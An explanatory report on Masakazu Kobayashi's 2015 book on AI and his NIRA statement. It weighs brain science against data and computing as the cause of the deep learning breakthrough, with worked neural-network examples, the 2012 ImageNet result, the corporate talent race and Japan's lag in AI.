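# Masakazu Kobayashi's account of the deep learning breakthrough in "AIの衝撃" (2015)

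## The book, its author and the technology it describes

Deep learning is a way of training computer programs on examples instead of writing out rules for them. In the first half of the 2010s, it brought sudden gains in image and speech recognition, and large technology companies began to compete over it. *AIの衝撃*, a paperback on AI by Masakazu Kobayashi (小林雅一), appeared during this competition, in March 2015. Its full title translates as "The Impact of AI: Is Artificial Intelligence the Enemy of Humanity?" Kodansha, a large Tokyo publisher, issued it as number 2307 of its Gendai Shinsho series.

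A shinsho (literally "new book") is a short, cheap paperback that explains one subject to general readers. Kodansha's second line of them, +α Shinsho, includes Takahiro Suzuki's *仕事消滅* (鈴木, 2017), a book on AI and the disappearance of jobs that has 214 pages and is 18 centimetres tall. Another publisher's shinsho on the same subject, *AI Shinsei* (2022), by Ryota Kobayashi and Shigeru Shinomoto, has 288 pages, and the University of Tokyo lists it as a "Paperback Pocket Edition". Shinsho suit managers, civil servants and students who want to follow the news but would not open a textbook, so they have little room for mathematics.

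Kobayashi's book came out in the same month as a competitor, Yutaka Matsuo's *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?") (松尾, 2015), which gave general readers a researcher's view of deep learning. Matsuo taught at the University of Tokyo and worked on the technology himself. His publisher's summary opens with Google and Facebook competing to develop AI, which suggests that the subject was already business news as well as a research topic.

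Kobayashi studied science but came to AI from the business side. Born in 1963, he earned a degree from the University of Tokyo's Faculty of Science and a master's from the same university. According to the author's note in NIRA's *人工知能の近未来* (2015), he then worked for the electronics manufacturer Toshiba, the business and technology magazine publisher Nikkei BP, and Yomiuri America, the Yomiuri newspaper group's American company. He also lectured part-time at Keio University's institute for media and communications research. In 2006 he joined the research institute of the telecommunications operator KDDI, where he was a research fellow when the book came out. He had been writing about AI since at least 2013, when Asahi published his earlier shinsho, *クラウドからAIへ* ("From the Cloud to AI").

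Kobayashi's career was that of an informed observer. He could read technical work, but nothing in his listed posts suggests that he trained neural networks for a living, and his employers were companies with a stake in the industry's direction. NIRA (the National Institute for Research Advancement), a Tokyo policy institute, credited him with "farsightedness in perceiving the direction of the IT industry" and with good advice to Japanese companies. The praise was a host's courtesy, but it does describe his job. When NIRA asked its contributors to recommend one book each, Matsuo named his own on deep learning, while Kobayashi chose a guide to developing a sense for markets, with a subtitle about knowing what will sell next.

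The recommendation accompanied a short statement by Kobayashi, in which he tells the story of deep learning in his own words. Shumpei Kumon, a scholar of the information society, interviewed him and four others for NIRA in May and June 2015, two or three months after the book appeared. The Japanese text came out on 10 August, and NIRA's English translation, *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came out in October. Kobayashi's part is about 320 words long in English. A quarter of it covers the history of AI from the 1950s to deep learning, and the rest covers new products, Japan's position and autonomous weapons.

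There is less evidence about the book itself. Hitotsubashi University's library catalogue gives the title, series, date and author of *AIの衝撃* but no table of contents. This report therefore takes Kobayashi's views from the 2015 statement rather than the book, and it is unclear how many of the book's pages deal with deep learning. He may well have argued in more detail in the book, or hedged more.

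### How a neural network learns

Kobayashi's history centres on neural networks, which take their name from the brain. Sasaki (佐々木, 2020), in *深層学習は脳の振る舞いを取り込めるのか* ("Can Deep Learning Take In the Behaviour of the Brain?"), explains that these networks grew out of attempts to understand the brain. Researchers represented nerve cells and their connections with simple formulas and asked how a large number of such units, each capable of very little, could together recognise things as a brain does. Sasaki adds, however, that engineers have since optimised the networks for efficient learning, and that many of the mechanisms they added differ greatly from how a brain works.

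A single unit is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has to judge from two measurements whether a tomato is ripe. The first tomato has size 1 and redness 2, and a person has labelled it ripe, which counts as 1; unripe would count as 0. The unit multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. Say the weights start at 0.4 for size and 0.2 for redness. The output is then

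0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

The right answer was 1, so the error is 0.2. Learning means changing the weights to make the error smaller, and the standard rule for a unit like this is

new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × input.

The learning rate is a small number that the programmer picks, here 0.1. The weight for redness becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.24. The weight for size becomes 0.42 by the same rule. Both corrections together raise the output for this tomato to 0.90 and halve the error.

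The rule includes the input because the input determines how much a change to its weight moves the output. Redness was 2 and size was 1, so a small change to the redness weight moves the output twice as far as the same change to the size weight, and the redness weight gets twice the correction. Mathematically, each correction is a step down the slope of the squared error.

The unit learns very little from one example. Suppose the second tomato is large, pale and unripe, with size 2 and redness 1. The new weights give 0.42 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 = 1.08, but the correct answer is 0. The error is now −1.08, so the rule cuts the size weight to about 0.20 and the redness weight to about 0.13. This improves the answer for the second tomato but worsens the one for the first, whose output drops to about 0.47. If the program keeps alternating between the two tomatoes, the weights settle near −1/3 for size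 and 2/3 for redness, which give exactly 1 for the first tomato and 0 for the second. The program has learned from the examples, without being told, that redness is a sign of ripeness.

### What extra layers add

A single unit cannot do some simple tasks, whatever its weights. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a unit receives 1 for each switch that is up and 0 for each that is down, and outputs "on" when the weighted sum exceeds some threshold. With both switches down, the sum is 0 and the lamp must be off, so the threshold cannot be below 0. With one switch up, the lamp must be on, so each weight alone must exceed the threshold. Since the threshold is not negative, the two weights together exceed it too, and the unit wrongly outputs "on" when both switches are up.

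A second layer solves the problem. One unit in the first layer checks whether at least one switch is up (sum above 0.5, with both weights at 1), and another checks whether both are up (sum above 1.5). A final unit subtracts the second result from the first and turns the lamp on if the difference is above 0.5. The first layer turns the raw inputs into two facts that make the decision easy.

The threshold is essential because stacking units that only added up weighted inputs would gain nothing. One layer could do the work of several, just as multiplying a number by six gives the same result as doubling it and then tripling it. The mathematician Noriko Arai, whom NIRA also interviewed in 2015, compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sums along which data vary most. Her comparison fits a network that only adds, but it leaves out what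 thresholds make possible, and even a network for the staircase lamp needs thresholds.

In the lamp example, a person chose the weights. For a network to find them itself, it needs a way to measure how much each unit in the first layer contributed to an error that appears only at the output. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the output and assigning each earlier unit a share of the error in proportion to the weight that connects it to the units after it. The program then corrects the earlier weights much as in the tomato example. A hard threshold doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights, so programmers replace it with a smoother curve or a bent line. Toyoaki Nishida (西田, 2017), in a history of AI prepared for Japan's communications ministry, dates backpropagation to 1986.

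Deep learning applies this to networks with many layers. In a network for photographs, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts such as an eye or a wheel, and the last to whole objects. Engineers used to design such features by hand, often over years, and the program learned only the final decision. In deep learning the network learns the features as well, so engineers can use the same method for photographs, speech and much else.

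For a long time, depth also made networks hard to train. Many early networks replaced the threshold with an S-shaped curve, usually one whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by that slope at every layer. Over ten layers, these factors alone shrink the correction to a millionth or less, so the first layers hardly learn unless large weights make up for the loss. Nishida's chronology lists deep learning in 2006, next to the name of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, twenty years after its entry for backpropagation.

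### The AI winter

Much of the time between those two dates falls in what Kobayashi, like many others, calls the "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest in AI. In his statement to NIRA, he dates its start to the end of the 1980s, after the field's early methods had reached their limits. He does not list those methods, but the best known were programs of hand-written rules. MYCIN, which Nishida's chronology places in 1974, advised doctors on infections by working through hundreds of such rules. Such programs could do well in a narrow field, but they took a lot of work to extend and failed on cases their developers had not foreseen.

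High expectations made the disappointment worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Kobayashi's short account leaves out an earlier downturn. Nishida lists two official reviews that did much to cause it: the American ALPAC report of 1966, which was harshly critical of machine translation, and the British Lighthill report of 1973, which was about as critical of AI as a whole. Japan went through the same pattern of boom and disappointment. The foreword to *AI白書 2017* (2017), a white paper from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), describes several earlier booms as passing fashions that brought society no great change.

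A winter in this sense is a shortage of money and attention, and research can continue through it. IPA makes this point about the years between booms in general, and neural networks are an example. Backpropagation dates from just before Kobayashi's winter. ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver's example, dates from 1989, when, by his dating, the winter had already begun. Much of the technique therefore already existed when money and attention returned.

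Kobayashi dates the end of the AI winter less exactly than the English translation suggests. In the translation, the field revives "in 2006", with the full-scale importation of findings from brain science. In the Japanese text from NIRA, he dates the revival to around 2006 (2006年ごろから). He also introduces deep learning with the words "for example" (例えば), which the translator left out. Without them, deep learning looks like the only result of the turn to brain science, rather than one of its results.

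## What caused the breakthrough: brain science, or data and computing power

In his statement to NIRA, Kobayashi credits brain science alone with the revival of AI and the advances in image and speech recognition that followed, but he names no finding or researcher. He mentions neither Hinton nor the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest begun in 2010 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Most accounts of the breakthrough start with the Hinton team's victory in that contest in 2012. Kobayashi's explanation is too general to test as it stands, but brain research could supply much of the missing detail.

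### The case for brain science

By the 1970s, experiments on animals suggested that experience shapes which features the visual system detects. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal stripes, and later found almost no cells in the visual cortex that responded to the missing direction. Sakaguchi and Kabashima, in *脳内情報表現への情報理論的アプローチ* ("An Information-Theoretic Approach to Representation in the Brain"), describe the first model of how such cells could form. Christoph von der Malsburg simulated cells that followed the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the connection between two cells grows stronger when the cell sending signals and the cell receiving them are active together. He held the total strength of each cell's connections constant, so one connection could grow stronger only if others weakened. After he showed the simulated cells lines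 in many directions, individual cells came to respond to particular directions without being programmed to.

A later experiment suggested that this kind of learning is not limited to vision. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and cells there also came to respond to lines. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, took this as a hint that the cortex has one general way of learning that programmers might copy.

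Sparse coding is an even closer link, because it began as a theory of the visual cortex and became a training method. A program describes a small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by a strength, and looks for the patterns and strengths that minimise

(error in rebuilding the patch)² + penalty × (sum of the strengths, ignoring signs).

The second term penalizes using many patterns at once, so most strengths end up at zero. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran such a program on pictures of nature, and the patterns it learned were short edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, Graham finds the same idea in early papers that helped start the deep learning revolution. For example, Ng and two colleagues added a sparseness condition to one of Hinton's networks in 2007 and compared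 its second layer with recordings from the second visual area of the brain.

The timing is also consistent with Kobayashi's account. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme under Hinton that brought computer scientists together with neuroscientists and psychologists. In Japan, a year before Kobayashi's book appeared, Yuji Ichisugi (2014) presented *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The Cerebral Cortex and Deep Learning") at a researchers' meeting. He matched parts of the brain with learning programs, pairing the visual cortex with deep learning and the basal ganglia with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He thought the models, though incomplete, were good enough to start assembling into a model of the whole brain.

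The best-known example of brain-like learning came from Google in June 2012. Quoc Le, Ng and colleagues trained a network on ten million unlabeled still pictures from YouTube. One unit learned to respond to human faces and another to cats, which made headlines. The researchers were partly testing an idea from neuroscience, that the brain contains cells specific to a single kind of object. The face unit alone distinguished faces from other things with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". This is striking for a network trained without labels, but far from reliable recognition. The experiment also needed 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days, so even this example depended heavily on data and computing power.

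### Training one layer at a time

The year 2006 in Kobayashi's account matches the publication of *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh. To get around the difficulty of training deep networks, they used unsupervised pre-training, in which a network's layers are trained on unlabelled data before the whole network is trained on the task. By then, many researchers had moved to a rival method, the support vector machine, according to Kazuhisa Fujita's teaching slides *ニューラルネットワークの歴史と手法3* ("History and Methods of Neural Networks 3", 2022).

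The program starts with the lowest layer and a picture, say of a handwritten digit. The pixels switch each unit in the layer on or off, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. The program then runs the connections backwards, so that the units redraw the picture, and feeds the redrawn picture in again. For every connection between a pixel and a unit, it applies the rule

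change in weight = learning rate × (pixel × unit for the real picture − pixel × unit for the redrawn one).

Suppose a pixel and a unit are both on (1) for the real picture, but the pixel is off (0) in the redrawn one. The bracket is 1 − 0 = 1, so the connection grows stronger and the unit becomes more likely to draw that pixel next time. If the unit draws a pixel that is off in the real picture, the bracket is 0 − 1 = −1 and the connection weakens. The weights settle once the redrawn pictures resemble the real ones. The program then freezes them and trains the second layer on the first layer's on-off patterns in place of pictures.

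Hinton's team trained a network of three such layers on 60,000 digits, added the labels at the top layer, and then fine-tuned all the layers together. On 10,000 new digits, the network made 125 mistakes, a small but real improvement on the best comparable network trained with plain backpropagation, which made about 150, and a support vector machine, which made 140. The same paper lists convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, with as few as 40 mistakes. They had the advantage of extra, distorted training pictures and built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, but they were trained by ordinary backpropagation.

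Brain science is only part of the background to this method. Hinton had long wanted to know how the brain learns, and the learning rule resembles Hebb's because each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. But the mathematics came from statistical physics through the Boltzmann machine, a network he developed with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski in the 1980s.

### The network that won in 2012

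Six years later, Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet challenge with a convolutional network, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Google bought their company soon afterwards. The network had five convolutional layers, followed by three ordinary ones, and 60 million weights. In the first layer, 96 detectors scanned the photograph for small patterns. Each covered 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and so had 363 weights, for a total of about 35,000. The same layer would have needed about 105 million weights if it had used separate detectors for every position in the picture.

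The training set contained 1.2 million labeled photographs. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two graphics processors, which are chips designed for video games that can do thousands of simple calculations at once. The network was too large for one processor's memory, so he split it across the two.

Even this much data was too little for a network of that size. Picking one label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The whole training set therefore supplied some 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. A network with so much freedom can memorize its examples and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To reduce it, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut many slightly different sections out of each photograph and mirrored them. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at every training step, so that no unit's output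 was useful only in combination with particular others. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a bent line, whose slope of 1 for every active unit avoids the shrinking corrections. In a smaller test network, the bent line made learning six times faster.

The contest's main measure was the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 15.3% for their best entry and 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo.

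Slides that Matsuo showed to foreign journalists at the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2016) give the winner's error rate as 16.4%. Both this figure and 15.3% are correct. The team got 16.4% by averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own pictures, and 15.3% after adding two that had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million labelled pictures. Comparing 16.4% with 26.2% is a fairer test of method, and the gap is still 9.8 percentage points. Matsuo's slides also give 25.7% for the 2011 winner, so the older methods had made no visible progress in a year.

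Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out unsupervised pre-training "to simplify our experiments", though they expected it to help. Deep learning's best-known success therefore did not use the technique that had made the 2006 work famous. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already shown in 2010 that deep networks could succeed without it. They trained ordinary deep networks with plain backpropagation on a graphics processor and got only 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong.

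It is therefore wrong to trace the technique behind the 2012 result directly to the 2006 method, even though Hinton took part in both. The 2006 paper did, however, persuade researchers to try deep networks again. Its method also contributed more directly to speech recognition, which Kobayashi mentions together with images. Hinton's students and researchers at Microsoft used pre-trained networks in the speech systems that beat the older methods around 2010.

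### Data, graphics processors and learned features

If pre-training was dispensable, the obvious alternative explanation is more data and faster machines. Convolutional networks already existed in 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 weights and took about three days to train on a workstation. The 2012 network had some 6,000 times as many weights and learned from about 160 times as many pictures, all much larger, in only about twice the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

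Many Japanese accounts from these years give much the same explanation. Reiko Kanda, introducing the issue of NIRA's series that carried Kobayashi's statement, credits the internet and faster computers, and treats brain science as one ingredient of deep learning. IPA cites computing power, data from smartphones and sensors, and deep learning itself. Mitsuo Kawato (2016), in *人工知能と脳計算論* ("AI and the Theory of Brain Computation"), describes deep learning as a combination of machine learning, big data and fast computing. His account is the strongest evidence because he runs a brain research laboratory and would have had good reason to credit his own field. He also contrasts AlphaGo, Google's program that had just beaten a leading Go professional, with the humanoid robots that kept falling over in an American competition, and attributes the difference to overfitting.

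Data and hardware do not explain everything, however. Every team in the 2012 contest had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, and anyone could buy the graphics cards in a shop. The winning program differed from the others because it learned which features to look for. According to the entry lists in Matsuo's FPCJ slides, one of the Tokyo team's entries instead added up the scores of four classifiers, each using a different set of features that people had designed, such as the directions in which brightness changes around a point.

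Matsuo centres his explanation on this difference. In 2015 slides for RIETI, a research institute attached to Japan's economy ministry, he called deep learning AI's breakthrough of 50 years. A review in the business magazine 産業能率 (2016), apparently of his March 2015 book, explains the key term, "features", as what one pays attention to in the data. The book reached many readers and, according to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab (2015), won the Okawa Publishing Award.

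A lecture of 6 March 2015 on the website of the electronics industry association JEITA (2015), apparently also by Matsuo, divides AI into four levels. At the third level, a heating system learns how much to heat at a given temperature, but a person has told it that temperature matters. At the fourth, the system discovers for itself that the difference from the day before also matters, because people accept a cooler room after a cold day. On this scale, the Tokyo entry was at the third level and the Toronto network at the fourth.

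This explains the 2012 result better than Kobayashi's account does, because it identifies something only the winner did. Its weakness is the word "breakthrough", since LeCun's network had already learned its own features in 1989, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularized backpropagation as a way to learn features in 1986. The change by 2012 was that learned features beat the best hand-made ones on a hard task with many kinds of objects, which required the data and the graphics processors.

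### What did come from the brain

The 2012 network did draw heavily on brain science, but on work done decades earlier. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to an edge at one place, while complex cells respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, based a program on this finding, the neocognitron, which he published in 1980. It alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected the same pattern at every position, with layers of "C-cells", which responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did. The network could therefore recognise a digit even when it had moved or changed shape slightly. Scaruffi (2018) writes in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that Fukushima discovered convolutions by studying the cat's visual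 system, but Hubel and Wiesel did the experiments, and Fukushima built on their results.

LeCun kept this architecture and trained it with backpropagation, and Krizhevsky enlarged it. Shin'ichi Asakawa (2019), asked to name a single game changer in AI, chooses the convolutional network in *人工知能* ("Artificial Intelligence"). Kobayashi is right that brain research contributed something essential, but for image recognition the decisive contribution came a quarter of a century earlier than he says, before the AI winter he describes.

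More recent borrowings from brain science contributed less. Krizhevsky and colleagues included a step in which strongly active units damp their neighbours, as real nerve cells do, and it lowered their top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that a deeper network gained nothing from it, and designers soon dropped it. In a summary of *Jinko-Chino ha koushite tsukurareru* ("This Is How AI Can Be Created"; Aihara, Makino and colleagues, 2017), which traces the histories of AI and brain research side by side, Kazuyuki Aihara wrote that many people expect machines to overtake humanity soon partly because they take deep networks for copies of the brain. Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017), in *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI*, treat AI that imitates the brain as a separate type from big-data AI, and one that had yet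 to reach practical use while the big-data type flourished.

Shun-ichi Amari's work is hard to classify as either brain science or computing. He was a mathematical engineer at the University of Tokyo who studied what networks of simple units could learn in principle. In 1967 he showed how to train a network with more than one layer by adjusting it in small steps in the direction that reduced its error, nearly two decades before backpropagation became popular. In 1972 he analysed a network that stores patterns and recovers them from incomplete versions. The American physicist John Hopfield made this kind of memory famous ten years later.

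Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The Nobel committee told the history largely as one of physics, in which Hopfield described his memory network with the mathematics of magnetic materials and Hinton built the Boltzmann machine on statistical physics. The committee presented the 2006 pre-training as a way to give a network a better starting point, and attributed the current boom to large amounts of data and growth in computing power. In its longer scientific account, it traced convolutional networks back to Fukushima and to Hubel and Wiesel. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared Boltzmann machines to enzymes because they had helped the field over a barrier, after which the field no longer needed them.

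The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber attacked the award, partly because of Amari's earlier work. But Amari (2025), in *AIの歴史と発展* ("The History and Development of AI"), calls the decision a splendid feat, though he notes that people were surprised that a prize for the principles of things went to AI.

Kobayashi, too, later emphasized the brain less. In *AIが人間を殺す日* (2017) ("The Day AI Kills People"), he describes neural networks as AI that draws on the brain only "to an extremely limited extent".

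## The company race and Japan's missed chance

The Toronto team's victory in 2012 led large companies to compete for the few researchers who knew how to train deep networks. Google bought Hinton's company in March 2013. In December Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had built the postcode network of 1989, and a month later Google bought the London start-up DeepMind. Kobayashi mentions no foreign company in his statement to NIRA, but all three deals were public more than a year before his book came out, so an informed account of AI from early 2015 could include them. The prices and details of the bidding became public later.

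### What the companies paid for

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever founded their company, DNNresearch, in 2012, with no product and no other staff. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013, saying that Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, but did not disclose the price. The journalist Cade Metz reported it in his book *Genius Makers* (2021). According to Metz, the founders held an auction by email in December 2012 from a hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the field's main conference was taking place. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the still tiny DeepMind all bid. Metz writes that Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google. The price came to almost $15 million per founder. A chapter summary in Kim Kyung-jin's Korean biography of Hinton (2026) describes the founders as three people put up for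 auction.

Facebook made LeCun an ordinary job offer, though an unusually high-level one. Mark Zuckerberg recruited him personally, according to Kazuo Ishii's 2022 review of LeCun's memoir, and LeCun kept his professorship at New York University.

The price of DeepMind is less certain. Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014 without disclosing the amount. The news agency AFP cited reports of $400 million to $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) put the rumoured price at around $600 million and said Facebook had reportedly wanted the company too. Metz gives $650 million. If he is right, the figures Kobayashi and other writers had in early 2015 were $150 million to $250 million too low.

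Either way, Google was mainly paying for people. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) treated the purchase as hiring a dozen deep learning researchers at over $33 million each. This exaggerates somewhat, since DeepMind employed several times that many people in all. But few people had worked on neural networks during the lean years, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all trying to hire them at once. The Economist reported that technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. Andrew Ng, by then at Baidu, told the magazine that companies attracted academics with computing power and large data sets, both of which were scarce at universities.

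In the week of the DeepMind deal, Mikio Braun (2014) wrote on his blog *Marginally Interesting* that he thought an "arms race" over deep learning had helped the founders get such a good price. He worried that the technology might turn out not to be worth it.

### How the bets turned out

DeepMind proved to be the best of the three investments. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and its head, Demis Hassabis, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures, as Asia Business Daily's *Another Godfather of AI, Kunihiko Fukushima* recounts. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined group builds Gemini, the family of models Google uses to compete with other leading AI companies.

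Google got less lasting value from DNNresearch because all three of its researchers eventually left. Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, Krizhevsky left in 2017, and Hinton left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Facebook, now Meta, kept LeCun for twelve years. His laboratory produced PyTorch, which became the standard software for building neural networks, but in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

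Anyone who picked Google and Facebook in March 2015 was therefore right about one of today's leading developers and partly right about another. Nobody could have named OpenAI, which started in December 2015 with pledges of over $1 billion. The Economist attributes its founding to the fear that a single company would gain too much influence over AI. Anthropic followed in 2021 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023. The companies of 2015 had the money and the data, but some of their researchers left to set up rivals.

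### Did Japan miss a chance?

None of the known bidders for DNNresearch or DeepMind was Japanese. In his statement to NIRA, Kobayashi attributed this to Japan's universities and companies overlooking the chance that deep learning had offered since 2006. By mid-2015 they were hurrying to catch up and founding AI institutes. He warned that this would waste taxpayers' money if it only kept up appearances. He argued that individual researchers needed to develop a broad outlook and sound judgement before Japan spent large sums on institutes and giant projects.

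Kobayashi's date of 2006 is too harsh on Japan, because only a few groups, most of them in Canada, saw the chance then. Most American and European laboratories overlooked it too. The years after 2012 are a fairer test, and here the evidence supports him. The University of Tokyo came second in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, so Japan did not lack skill in image recognition, but its researchers were very good at a method that had just become obsolete.

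Many of them were slow to accept this. In 2016 the economy ministry asked a specialist to help plan two sessions on deep learning for the annual meeting of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. One academic joked that nobody would come to a session with "deep learning" in its title. The specialist describes this in *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* (2017), an article on nippon.com, and adds that hardly any Japanese university or research organisation had a dedicated deep learning researcher. Five months after the meeting, Google released a neural network translation system that clearly outdid the older methods, on which Japanese language researchers had spent most of their effort. One person's anecdotes are thin evidence about a whole profession, but they describe the failure of judgement that Kobayashi had in mind.

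The same article is less reliable on history. It dates Japanese interest in thinking machines to the mid-1980s, which leaves out Amari and Fukushima. In 1982 Japan launched its own giant project, the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, with ¥57 billion from the trade ministry. The project tried to build AI on logical reasoning and produced no lasting industry. It is the obvious precedent for Kobayashi's warning, but he does not mention it.

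### Matsuo's two years

Matsuo was much more hopeful. His statement in the same issue of NIRA's series contradicts Kobayashi's on the main point, though it was not a reply to it. Matsuo thought that Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers who had built deep learning systems themselves, and would then have a real chance of winning. He argued that Japan needed AI more than other countries did because its population was ageing and it had too few workers. Japan's AI society also had about 3,000 members, compared with about 5,000 in the international one. And because AI consisted of algorithms, he thought the Japanese language would not be the handicap it had been on the internet.

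*Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a nippon.com article that is apparently also by Matsuo, came out in Japanese on the same day as NIRA's issue and adds detail to the argument. It places Japan in a "second pack" far behind the leaders, but describes the Fifth Generation project as rightly aimed and too early, since there was no web to supply data. According to the article, the project left Japan a valuable legacy because its students had become the professors now training the next generation. The article also says deep learning should suit Japan's manufacturers, who could build it into robots and machines and whose engineers were used to patient fine-tuning.

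The claim about the professors is the weakest part. The 2017 article describes many of the leading professors as little better than novices in deep learning, because they had spent their careers on other kinds of AI. A count of society members doesn't show how many could train a deep network. The argument about language held for pictures and sensors, but large language models learn from text, and the web has far more text in English than in Japanese. Foreign companies still taught their models good Japanese, so the language did not protect the home market either.

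Matsuo did try to train the engineers. By February 2021, Matsuo Lab had taught more than 6,000 students and working adults in courses on deep learning and data science, but the early numbers were small. An advanced deep learning course had 33 participants in 2016, and two such courses had 138 in total in 2017. A practical course that year drew 1,906 applicants and accepted 296. Demand was clearly high, but two years was too short to train engineers on a national scale.

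For one company, though, the forecast was off by only about half a year. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up that the 2015 article called a star prospect, released the deep learning software Chainer in June 2015. Chainer worked out the structure of a network as the program ran, which made unusual designs easier to try, and Facebook's PyTorch later took the same approach. In November 2017 Preferred Networks used 1,024 graphics processors to train a network on the ImageNet pictures in 15 minutes. Facebook had needed an hour for the same task that June. By this measure, Japanese engineers had caught up. But at the end of 2019 Preferred Networks stopped developing Chainer and switched to PyTorch, which had far more users.

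### Institutes, salaries and money

Japan soon opened the institutes that Kobayashi distrusted. In May 2015 the economy ministry opened an AI research centre within AIST, its national research institute, under Jun'ichi Tsujii, who had worked at Microsoft's laboratory in China. Matsuo's lecture slides *人工知能の未来* ("The Future of AI") list him as head of the centre's planning team from 2015, so he had a stake in it. In 2016 the science ministry opened a centre at the research institute RIKEN, under the machine learning theorist Masashi Sugiyama.

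Both centres did useful work. AIST opened a large shared computer for AI in 2018, which gave Japanese researchers some of the computing power they had lacked, and Sugiyama's group became known for methods of learning from unreliable labels. But neither centre produced anything with the impact of AlphaGo or closed the gap with the leaders. In 2017 IPA was still warning that foreign companies' AI businesses might take over the market. The foreword to its next white paper on AI, *AI白書2019*, described Japan as far behind the United States and China.

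The 2019 white paper also contains an explanation that neither Kobayashi nor Matsuo had given NIRA. In a conversation printed at the front, the management consultant Kazuhiko Toyama blames the way Japanese companies employ people. He says a graduate of one of Tokyo's best AI laboratories could start on ¥20 million or ¥30 million a year on the world market, but many Japanese companies paid every graduate the same starting salary. Hideyuki Nakashima, who chaired the white paper's editorial committee, adds that employers asked universities for better PhDs and then offered them no more money. This fits the events of 2013 and 2014, when Google could pay millions for a single researcher. Even Toyota, when it committed $1 billion to AI research in late 2015, put the laboratory's headquarters in Silicon Valley.

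Toyama concluded that most Japanese companies should use other people's AI and not try to develop their own. He thought training 10,000 AI researchers was about as realistic as producing a hundred baseball players like Shohei Ohtani. Nakashima said Matsuo still believed Japan could win in research as well, and conceded that Matsuo might be right in some fields.

By the mid-2020s the gap was very wide. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024 and 15 from China, and listed none from Japan. It put private investment in AI that year at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and about $0.9 billion in Japan. Japanese groups built language models, but mostly small ones. Fugaku-LLM, which universities and companies trained on the country's fastest supercomputer and released in 2024, has 13 billion weights, compared with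 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Two of the three founders of Sakana AI, Japan's best-known new AI company, are former Google researchers from abroad, so Tokyo can attract such people, though not yet in large numbers.

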